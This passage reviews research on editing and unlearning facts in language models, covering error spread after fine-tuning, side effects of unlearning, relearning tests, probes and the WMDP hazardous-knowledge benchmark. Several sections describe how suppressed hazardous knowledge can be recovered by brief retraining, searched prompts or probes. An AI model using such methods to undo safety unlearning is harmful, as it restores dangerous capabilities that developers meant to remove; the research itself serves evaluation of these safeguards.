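Later work supports the basic idea but shows that the separation doesn't work equally well in every layer. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained an image classifier on ordinary photos plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, the classifier did nearly as well as before on photos but gave the memorised label for less than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy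 on photos and noise rose together as they kept more directions.

The result also depended on the data they used to measure curvature. In a version with 10% wrong labels, one late layer separated memorised from ordinary images much better when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images. Similarly, if the text used to measure a language model's curvature contained many business articles, directions for recalling CEOs might look less flat and be kept. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased anything permanently, and Bernstein and colleagues stress that the method can't delete chosen items.

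### When a model learns a false answer

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (September 2026) seems to find the opposite, that popular facts are damaged most. It uses FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. Two facts are one link apart if they share an entity. For example, a fact about Dallas and a fact about Chicago are neighbours if both have the United States as their answer.

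The researchers used LoRA fine-tuning to train false answers into four models, from Qwen3.5 2B to Gemma 4 31B. For each false fact, they wrote 150 questions that expressed it and mixed in 500 unrelated questions to limit general damage. They then tested up to 30 other facts at each distance, from one to five links away. The *flip rate* is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

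Across about 139,000 tests, the flip rate was 21% for Gemma 4 31B, 34% for Qwen3.6 27B, 38% for Qwen3.5 2B and 52% for Qwen3.5 9B. In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, even when the false fact itself had a rare answer.

The study's measure of popularity, the number of facts that point to an answer, is only loosely related to fame. The count correlated at 0.41 with how often Wikipedia mentions an entity and at 0.26 with page views. For example, the sports channel ESPN has at least 15 links in the graph, but its name appeared only once in the Wikipedia sample.

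High counts also tend to come from relations with few possible answers. If 10,000 cities belong to 200 countries, each country is the answer to 50 facts on average, whereas if 10,000 companies each have their own CEO, each CEO is the answer to one. A group of "popular" facts will therefore have many countries and few CEOs as answers, so the flips could be due to the relation rather than the answer's popularity. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't separate the two. It also isn't obvious that having few possible answers should raise the flip rate, since it makes a lucky guess more likely.

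The idea that errors spread along links is less convincing. In a later test on Qwen3.5 9B, the flip rate was 94% at one link and 75% at five. Five links isn't far in a graph where so many facts point to the United States, and the slow decline suggests that much of the damage depended little on exact distance. Strict scoring may also raise the flip rates, because a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as a flip.

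It's also unclear whether changing popular facts does more damage than changing rare ones. The main comparison mostly suggests that it does, most clearly in Qwen3.5 9B. But in the later test on the same model, updates to rare facts caused an average flip rate of 85%, compared with 80% for popular ones. Each group had only ten updates.

### Similar subjects get the same push

Controlled experiments help explain why nearby facts flip. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no such fall when they left the new facts out, so the damage came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

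They then varied how much the new subjects resembled old ones. Every new fact placed an invented location in a real country, so the relation and the possible answers stayed the same. Some locations had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two other sets mixed the two styles. The table shows the results after the model learned 10,000 facts of each kind.

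| Names of the new locations | Similarity to real cities before training (cosine) | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the loss on old facts was 39 points for recombined names and at most 4 for random identifiers. If limited capacity were the cause, the model should have lost old facts in both cases.

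Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links each subject's vector *k* to an answer's vector *u*. One training step on a new subject *j* with answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents both as cities. The model keeps an old fact if the correct answer's lead is larger than the total shift.

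This seems to conflict with FACTPROP, where similarity between entity names had almost no correlation with flips (0.05). But FACTPROP compared spelling, and a model may represent two names similarly even when they share few letters, as Milan and Lisbon do. When the names were almost identical, 64% of the facts flipped, compared with about 35% when they were very different. The almost identical pairs made up less than 1% of the tests.

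### Why rare and popular facts can both be fragile

The results of the curvature study and FACTPROP can both be right because their methods change the weights differently. The curvature method removes support that few inputs use. The LoRA training in FACTPROP adds support for a wrong answer, and facts with many similar subjects are the most vulnerable to it.

An invented example shows how the order can reverse. A model stores one city's country and one company's CEO. Each fact's score in the table is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one. A false update about another city raises a wrong answer to each fact by 8 points times the overlap between that city and the fact's subject. This overlap is 0.7 for the stored city and 0.1 for the company.

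| | City's country | Company's CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Lead from shared directions | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Lead from private directions | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total lead before any change | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Lead after removing private directions | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Lead after the false update | −1.6 | 1.2 |

Removing private directions makes the model lose the CEO, while the false update makes it lose the city's country, even though the country started with the bigger lead. Nobody has run both methods on the same facts, so this comparison shows only that the findings are compatible. The studies also measure popularity differently. For instance, few facts may point to a particular band, even if the relation between a band and its singer is in the group that survived the curvature method.

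A model can change its answer about an old fact without losing the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) argues that a model at first makes similar mistakes on all the new facts, so early training mainly corrects what those mistakes have in common. This correction also changes the model's answers about old facts, but the change reverses later, as the model learns each new fact separately.

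Much of the damage also seems avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy, which cut the loss on known facts from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new ones. Limiting how far the weights could move helped much less. In FACTPROP, a similar penalty on just 100 facts with popular answers lowered the average flip rate in Qwen3.5 9B from 80% to 68%. Protecting 100 rare facts lowered it to 72%, and protecting 100 random ones lowered it to 75%. Since rare facts worked better than random ones, this suggests that popularity isn't all that matters.

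### Facts about the same subject

ROME's rank-one edits should most disturb other facts about the edited subject, because those facts share nearly the same key. *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small GPT-2-style models trained only on artificial facts linking 200 entities through 50 relations.

After an edit, the models still gave the right answer for only 17% to 57% of other facts about the same subject, compared with at least 99% of facts that had the same relation but a different subject. The links came from random graphs, so knowing one fact should have been little help in predicting another. An edit can therefore damage other facts about the same subject even when those facts are arbitrary.

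The usual locality score can miss this damage because it tests the same relation with other subjects, where Takahashi and colleagues found almost none. The pairwise score misses more of it because it only checks whether the original answer is still more probable than the edit's new answer. In one 12-layer model, that was true 82% of the time for other questions about the subject, but the original answer remained the model's actual answer only 25% of the time.

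Takahashi and colleagues also looked for properties that predict the damage:

- *Subject.* In graphs where a few entities had most of the links, editing a well-connected subject lowered accuracy more, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94. In graphs with evenly spread links, the correlations were about 0.3.
- *Relation.* Among facts about the edited subject, those that changed had relations whose vectors were more similar to the edited relation's.
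- *Object.* In most models, facts that changed had answers in slightly more crowded regions of the model's internal space. The differences were often tiny, and one of the six models showed the reverse.

The result for subjects may partly reflect how many facts each subject has. If every edit ruins 60% of a subject's other facts, a subject with 40 of them loses 24, while a subject with five loses three. Total accuracy then falls further for the well-connected subject, even though each of its facts is no more likely to be ruined.

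These models are tiny, and every name in them is a single token, so the percentages probably don't carry over to ordinary language models. But the underlying problem also appears in larger ones. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used ROME and MEMIT to edit several facts about one subject in models up to Llama 2 7B. Later edits partly undid earlier ones, and in GPT-J the two edits' keys had a cosine similarity close to 1. When the edits were about different subjects, later edits did much less damage to earlier ones. This problem rarely shows up on CounterFact because the dataset averages only 1.1 facts per subject.

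Structured facts may face an additional risk. Models sometimes represent related entities in a pattern that reflects how they are related, such as a cycle for the days of the week. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports that a single edit can distort the whole pattern in small models trained on artificial graphs and, for the days of the week, in Llama and Mamba models. Facts with no shared pattern can't be damaged in this way.

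### Facts in the same words

Unlearning one fact can affect others that share little with it except their phrasing. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) compares the weight changes that would make Llama 3.2 1B unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" with those that would make it unlearn other sentences. A similarity of 100% means the two changes point in exactly the same direction.

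| Sentence | Similarity to unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The same French fact in German | 54% |
| The same French fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The same French fact in Russian | 16% |
| The same French fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| What salt, diamond and other substances contain | 7–10% |

By this measure, unlearning a fact affects other facts phrased the same way more than it affects the same fact in another language. A training step can make "Paris" less likely by weakening the link between France and Paris, or by weakening the model's response to "The capital of … is", which affects its answers for every capital.

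The figures describe the initial direction of the weight change, not how many answers the model would lose, and each comes from a single sentence or a handful. The low Portuguese score is odd because the sentence closely resembles the Spanish one. But tests of actual answers show a similar pattern. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that removing knowledge of an entity did more harm to questions with a similar sentence structure than to questions on the same topic or about related entities. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* also reports that similarly worded text produces internal vectors and gradients like those of the forgotten text.

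Arbitrary facts are probably vulnerable to this kind of damage. One person's birthday doesn't predict another's, but people state nearly all birthdays in the same few ways. Making a model unlearn one stranger's birthday could therefore weaken its recall of many others, unless the method acts only on what is specific to that person. Sondej and Yang show that a method can partly do this. When they made a model unlearn France's capital, they used Italy's capital to identify which parts of the weight change were likely to affect other facts. When they blocked changes to individual weights, the effect on Spain's capital was still 33% as large as the effect on a reworded version of the French fact. Blocking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced this to 5%.

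Removing facts also tends to do more damage to material with a similar meaning. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorted test material into three groups by distance from the forget set. Gradient ascent in Llama 3.1 8B multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 5.2 in the nearest group, 3.8 in the middle one and 2.4 even in the furthest. The order was the same for every model and method tested. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *GONE* (2026) likewise found the most damage among retained facts whose internal vectors were closest to those of the forget set.

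An evaluation can miss this damage if it samples the wrong neighbours. Peleg and colleagues tested models that appeared to retain knowledge well on an existing benchmark, which used the same retain questions for training and testing. They found substantial over-forgetting when they added questions at several distances from the removed topic, including some that copied the form of a forget question but asked about someone unrelated, such as the sprinter Usain Bolt. Similarly worded questions also help during unlearning. When Chang and Lee put them in the retain set, the model retained more knowledge on such questions and did as well or better on the other kinds they tested.

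## How can one test that a fact is gone?

The best available test of whether a fact is gone is to retrain the unlearned model on some of the removed facts and see whether it also recovers the others. The result is clear only when the facts can't be inferred from one another, so the test suits arbitrary facts better than structured ones. In that case, recovering a fact shows that it was still in the model, but failing to recover it doesn't prove that it's gone.

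### Absent, or just not stated

A model can fail to give an answer that it has stored, even when nobody has tried to make it forget anything. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where such a model ranks the correct answer above every wrong one but doesn't produce it in 1,000 attempts. This happened for 7.2% of questions on average.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, models that reasoned before answering recovered a substantial share of the stored facts they had otherwise failed to recall. A model's failure to recall a fact after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the fact is gone.

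### A definition for facts that nobody can guess

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal by what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and someone had trained a model on text giving that year and then applied the same unlearning method. If unlearning removes the year completely, nobody can tell from the final weights which year the training text gave.

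Write *Y* for the answer, θ for the weights after training, and *U* for the unlearning procedure. The fact is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely, the answer contains one bit, and the unlearned weights must reveal none of it.

Deeb and Roger apply this definition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. It would be too strict for structured facts. As long as the weights contain the fact that a town is in France, they also contain information about which language people speak there, even if unlearning has erased every direct trace of the language.

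The definition also rules out suppressing an answer too much. An unlearned model that gets four-option questions right only 2% of the time, instead of the 25% expected from guessing, must still distinguish the correct option from the others. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) reports that some methods made a model recite forgotten news articles even less than a model retrained without them, but also substantially damaged knowledge that the model should have kept.

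Nobody can compute this mutual information for a real model, since that would require training many models on different versions of history. Researchers have to estimate it by trying to extract the answer from the model.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger randomly split the removed facts into two parts, *T* and *V*. They retrain the unlearned model on *T* and then test it on *V*. The facts in *T* give almost no information about those in *V*, so retraining shouldn't teach the model the answers for *V*. But if unlearning only made the model less likely to state a whole group of facts, retraining on *T* may reverse this for *V* as well.

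They ran this relearning test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using four datasets.

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Event years | Years of major 20th-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into ten categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
| Deduplicated WMDP | Questions about biology and cybersecurity related to hazardous knowledge | Pretraining |
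| Random birthdays | Random birth years for invented people | Fine-tuning |

The original WMDP had 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, many of which relied on the same information. To keep the facts independent, Deeb and Roger removed any questions that looked too similar, which left 785.

They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training on random incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences to make the model unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

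They measured the *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method and dataset. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, retraining restored high accuracy on the event years.

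A test like this is useful only if it can detect hidden knowledge, so Deeb and Roger also tried it on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught the model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so whatever the first half had stored was still there. The model also had to keep other birthdays, so it couldn't block all of them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

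This accuracy gives a lower limit on how much information the unlearned weights contained. If there are *n* equally likely options and the error rate is *e*, a result called Fano's inequality says that the weights contain at least

log₂ n − H(e) − e · log₂(n − 1)

bits about each answer on average, where H(e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *e*. With four options and an error rate of 17%, this comes to 2 − 0.66 − 0.27, or about 1.1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the answer.

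The formula gives no upper limit, so a low score doesn't show that little information is left. Deeb and Roger explain that their test could miss hidden facts if a method hides each one in a different part of the model, because undoing this for the facts in *T* wouldn't uncover those in *V*.

### Why the birthdays were different

For the random birthdays, however, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on incorrect answers.

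The experiment doesn't show that arbitrary facts are easier to remove, because the model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and everything else through pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Chew and colleagues saw a similar contrast in image-processing models, which forgot invented faces much faster than real ones.

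The event years also count against arbitrariness as the explanation. The options for the year Juan Carlos I became king were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, and general knowledge of history helps little in choosing between them. These facts are nearly as arbitrary as the birthdays, but they came back. A better experiment would teach a model some random birthdays during pretraining and others by fine-tuning, then unlearn both sets in the same way.

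The birthday result was also sensitive to a small mistake in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the unlearned facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the same two methods. It isn't clear why a few duplicates mattered so much.

### Correcting for guesses

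The correction for lucky guesses about athletes' sports also works for other relations. If guesses succeed at a rate *g*, the share of a model's original knowledge that remains is

(accuracy after − g) / (accuracy before − g).

For example, suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 45%.

| Possible answers | Success rate of guessing | Knowledge remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Three, equally likely | 33.3% | (45 − 33.3) / (95 − 33.3) = 19% |
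| Four, equally likely | 25% | (45 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 29% |
| Open-ended | about 0% | 45 / 95 = 47% |

The same drop in accuracy means the model lost much more knowledge about athletes' sports than about books' authors. Comparing raw accuracy would hide this difference.

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate doesn't include this correction, but that makes little difference for pretrained knowledge. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 70.4%, and the corrected rate would still be 83%.

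The correction matters more for the birthdays. If the original model scored 95%, a model that only guessed among four options would have a recovery rate of 26%. Deeb and Roger also ran the retraining on a model that had never learned the birthdays and got at most 31.2% accuracy, which would be a recovery rate of 33%. A rate below 35% could therefore mean that retraining recovered almost nothing.

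Guessing can also be more accurate than choosing an option at random. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's four-option biology questions. For 32% of these questions, three language models all chose the correct answer after seeing only the options. A model could therefore score 45% on this test without any relevant knowledge.

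The best estimate of the guessing rate comes from a model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about the biology being tested. The ordinary model scored 53% on the full set of questions, and a model trained on strictly filtered data scored 40%. If unlearning lowered the ordinary model's score to 45%, the usual correction with a guessing rate of 25% would suggest that 72% of its knowledge remained. Using the filtered model's score as the guessing rate would lower that estimate to 40%.

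Even the filtered model may infer some answers. It still scored 35% after O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that the three models could answer from the options alone, perhaps because general biology helps with some of the remaining questions.

### When recovery is only inference

If retraining brings back a structured fact, the model may have inferred it from the retraining data. For example, when Guo and colleagues retrained models on half of the basketball players, the retraining data also revealed the sport of the other half.

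The same thing can happen with facts that look independent. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with TOFU's fictional authors and Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, which therefore had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Training the model on 100, 200 or 500 TOFU questions, converted to multiple choice, significantly improved its accuracy on the remaining questions. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model choose the right answer, so improvement in a relearning test on TOFU doesn't prove that the unlearned model had kept anything.

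Making facts less related creates the opposite problem, because hidden facts may be harder to bring back. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tested this with the pair of names "Anthony Mark". After a model had unlearned the pair, training it on text that contained only "Anthony" could bring back "Mark", so the model must have kept the association. Recovery was more successful when the original training data had repeated the pair more often. But it depended on a strong link between the retraining text and the missing answer, and one stranger's birthday has no such link to another's. So if a birthday doesn't come back, the retraining may have been too weak to reveal it.

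One test is to retrain the model on text that couldn't teach the missing facts and see whether it recovers them. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the biology questions. Models that had learned the biology and then had it suppressed quickly recovered it, while models trained on filtered data didn't improve. This test can also work for structured knowledge if the new text contains nothing from which the model could infer the missing facts.

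Retraining on very few examples also helps. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a model that had unlearned WMDP's biology questions with RMU. Training it on five examples from the *retain* set raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. It's hard to see how five examples could have taught it the answers to more than a thousand questions. However, in Feng and colleagues' own tests, retraining restored much less of the score for some unlearning methods when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of their letters.

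Even a prompt can contain information about the answers. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that searches for 100 tokens to put before every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can contain

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

They estimate that listing the correct options for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions would take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. In principle, then, the answers could come from the prompt itself.

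To test whether this could happen in practice, they trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test answers, then used that copy and seven of the questions to find a prompt that raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have contained hints about the answers, or just helped the model handle multiple-choice questions, so a higher score under this kind of attack doesn't prove that the model had kept the knowledge it was supposed to forget.

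For structured facts, the right test also depends on what the unlearning was meant to achieve. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, distinguish removing the influence of particular training data from removing a concept. If a model can still infer a fact from other sources, the unlearning has failed only if the aim was to remove the concept. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses this stricter standard. It collects related facts that a model still knows and uses other language models to judge whether someone could infer the removed fact from them. By this measure, unlearning methods were often much less effective than they had appeared.

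### What probes can and can't find

Probes, which read a fact from a model's internal vectors, worked for athletes' sports because each sport had hundreds of examples. They can't work for people's fathers because almost none of the fathers in the test appeared as answers in the probe's training data.

Probes also miss information that is in the weights but doesn't reach the vectors. RMU scrambles the vectors for forgotten topics, and Deeb and Roger note that probes get low accuracy on RMU models even though carefully designed prompts can still extract the knowledge. A successful probe is therefore better evidence that a fact remains than a failed probe is that it's gone.

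In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (a different paper from the 2025 one), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built probes that can write open-ended answers. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a new output layer on part of the forget set, then tested it on the rest. These probes recovered substantial information from models unlearned with several methods, including RMU, which had looked robust to simpler probes. In one example, a news article gave 2005 as the year of a party. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO answered 2004 and 2000, but probes at layer 28 of both models answered 2005.

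A model's output probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores of possible tokens. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 7, 6 and 5. A change in the internal vector that raises every score equally therefore has no effect on the output, so the vector could contain the forgotten answer without the output revealing it. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the vector can contain a large amount of information even when the output contains none. Evidence that this actually happens has to come from the probes, because the proof shows only that it is possible.

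A probe this powerful needs the same control as a relearning test. Questions about news articles can share topics and wording, so a probe trained on some of them might learn to guess the answers to others. Running the probe on a model that never saw the articles would show how much the probe can guess.

One can also measure how much unlearning changed the model. Ataee and Triantafillou compare how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight before and after unlearning. In their tests of 12 methods on four models, methods with similar forgetting scores could have very different effects inside the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed this sensitivity by 7% for hazardous text and by 6% for related text whose content the model should have kept. Three other methods changed it by less than 0.1% for both. A tiny change is a reason to doubt that a method removed much, but a large change could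 just as easily come from damage to the model.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the fact

The most direct check is to compare the unlearned model with one trained on everything except the removed facts. This is rarely practical for large models, but Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, did it for nine small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They taught each model invented facts, some to forget and some to keep, then trained a matching reference model in the same way without the facts to forget.

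A common way to use such a reference is to check whether the unlearned model gives similar probabilities on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that this check favours models that still know the facts. On new wordings, the models that passed had an average loss 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned the facts, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

They propose a better test that doesn't need the retrained reference. It uses control facts, which are invented in the same way but which the model never learned. For each fact, they measure how much the unlearned model's loss differs from that of the base model, which knew neither the forgotten facts nor the controls:

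Δ = loss(unlearned model) − loss(base model).

If the values for the facts a model was meant to forget are clearly lower than those for control facts, the model still has some knowledge of them. Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, the test rejected all 45 models that hadn't unlearned anything and accepted 44 of the 45 retrained reference models.

The test needs enough control facts to work. With *m* forgotten facts and *n* controls, the chance that all the forgotten facts have the lowest values by luck is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose *m* items from *m* + *n*. With four of each, that's 1 in 70. Yang and Yeung required a chance below 1 in 400 because they were comparing 20 unlearned models, so with four controls no model could have failed, however much it remembered. With 16 controls, the chance fell to 1 in 4,845.

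The test fails for facts that a model can infer. On TOFU, a model retrained without the forgotten authors had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on questions about them, compared with about 8 on the control questions. The test therefore rejected every unlearned model, and it would have done so even if unlearning had worked perfectly. A model can predict a structured fact it never learned, so its loss on never-learned facts of another kind doesn't show what its loss should be once the structured fact is gone.

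Yang and Yeung measure this problem with a quantity they call headroom:

headroom = loss(model trained without the fact) − loss(model trained with it).

Headroom resembles the measure of predictability in bits, but applies to a particular model. It is the difference in loss between a model that never saw the fact and one that learned it. If a model that never saw a stranger's birthday spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, its loss is ln 365, or about 5.9. If a model that learned the date has almost no loss, the headroom is about 5.9. For the language of a French town, both models may have almost no loss, so the headroom is close to zero and there is little for a test to detect.

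One can also estimate headroom without retraining by giving the base model the related facts in its prompt. In an experiment where Yang and Yeung controlled how easily each fact could be inferred, these estimates ranked the cases almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97). A tester could use them to judge in advance which facts the comparison can check.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a fact is gone. Only 28% of the unlearned models that passed behaved like models that had never learned the facts, within the variation between retraining runs. Yang and Yeung also built a model that kept all its knowledge but had 10 points subtracted from the scores of the answers it was supposed to forget. In 12 of the 45 cases, it passed this test and all their other checks based only on the model's outputs. Retraining would have exposed it, because such a model relearns the facts almost immediately.

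Comparing a model's internal vectors with those of a retrained model has a different weakness, because a low similarity can mean either that the model kept knowledge or that unlearning damaged it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with ten models retrained without one class of images. One method, SCRUB, reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, as retraining did. But its vectors for those images had a similarity of only 0.52 to those of the retrained models, compared with 0.58 for the original model and 0.80 for an additional retrained model. Another method scored 0.02, but it had also damaged the classifier, which was only 28% accurate on the classes it should have kept.

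A model can behave almost exactly as if it had never learned something and still contain traces of it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean text, then trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had seen only English. The copy became almost indistinguishable from the English-only model, but it learned Korean much faster when they trained both on Korean text. A model with random initial weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the faster learning must have come from something left in the original weights. This experiment tested a skill, not individual facts.

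Slow relearning isn't proof of removal either. *DETER* (2026) suppressed knowledge of a topic during pretraining, in addition to filtering out documents about it. The resulting models were substantially harder to teach that topic than models trained only on filtered data, so a model can relearn more slowly than one that was never taught. Some of this resistance may depend on how hard the tester tries. After trying many learning rates on a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make fine-tuning harder, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester could also teach the model invented facts of the same kind. If it learns those unusually slowly too, slow relearning is weak evidence that the old facts are gone.

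## What does this mean for removing hazardous knowledge?

Unlearning is probably best suited to hazardous details that few documents contain and that nobody can work out from general science. It seems less suited to common scientific background, and least suited to practical skills such as finding flaws in software. This ranking is mostly an inference, because the evidence on frequency, predictability and connections comes from facts about capitals, book authors, athletes and invented people. Studies of hazardous knowledge usually report a single score for a mixture of details, background and skills.

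### Specifics, background and skill

Hazardous knowledge includes at least three different things:

- *Rare specifics* are details that appear in few documents and don't follow from general principles, such as an exact setting in a specialised procedure.
- *Common background* is what students learn from textbooks, such as how viruses copy themselves or how a computer manages its memory.
- *Practical skill* is the ability to do something, such as working out why an experiment failed or finding a mistake in unfamiliar code.

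| | Rare specifics | Common background | Practical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training data | Low | High | Hard to count |
| Predictable from other knowledge? | Mostly not | Largely | Depends on general ability |
| Connections to harmless knowledge | Few | Many | Harmless tasks use the same skill |

The frequency results apply most directly to specifics and background. Models kept more of the knowledge they had seen often, so a detail from a handful of papers should be easier to unlearn than a textbook principle. But the removal of a rare detail can also look more complete than it is, because a small change can stop a model from giving a detail it could barely recall.

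Predictability affects whether a model can recover knowledge after it is removed. A model can rebuild much of the common background from the science it still knows, but it can't rebuild arbitrary details this way. Rare details aren't always arbitrary, though. The melting point of some material may appear in only one paper, yet a chemist could estimate it from similar materials. A developer who sorted hazardous facts only by frequency would group rare facts that can be estimated with ones that nobody could guess.

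Removing a well-connected fact would probably damage more of the model's other knowledge. Unlearning a fact mostly damages other facts that the model processes similarly, and there are many more of these for a textbook principle than for an isolated detail. In one study, well-connected facts were also the least likely to survive gradient ascent. It may therefore be possible to remove background knowledge, but probably only along with much of the science around it. Removing rare specifics could also do some damage, because scientists describe harmless and dangerous procedures in much the same style.

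These findings are hard to apply to skills, because a skill doesn't have a subject, relation and object, and no sentence in the training data states it. The closest evidence is the curvature study by Merullo and colleagues, where removing memorised text barely affected logical reasoning but made mathematical performance worse. A method that removes rarely used weights may therefore leave a general ability intact, along with its harmful uses.

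### The WMDP benchmark

Most research on removing hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Deeb and Roger started from a smaller version. To avoid including truly dangerous information, experts asked about knowledge that leads to it, resembles it or forms part of it. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together.

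RMU scrambles a model's internal vectors for hazardous text. It lowered one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues report similar results for CUT, a forerunner of RMU. CUT pushes the vectors in the direction that separates "You are a novice" from "You are an expert" in prompts about a hazardous topic. The table compares CUT with SCRUB, an older unlearning method.

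| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr 7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

General knowledge dropped only slightly, but neighbouring subjects were seriously damaged. After CUT, Zephyr scored well on college biology and computer science, but much worse on virology and computer security. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which provided little information about which related knowledge to keep. The team didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the loss of general abilities.

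The WMDP Benchmark also withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after CUT. This is encouraging, because CUT trained on scientific papers and not on any of the questions. But it could also mean CUT suppressed a whole topic without deleting the individual details. Suppression would fit the relearning results on WMDP, where retraining on some facts brought others back.

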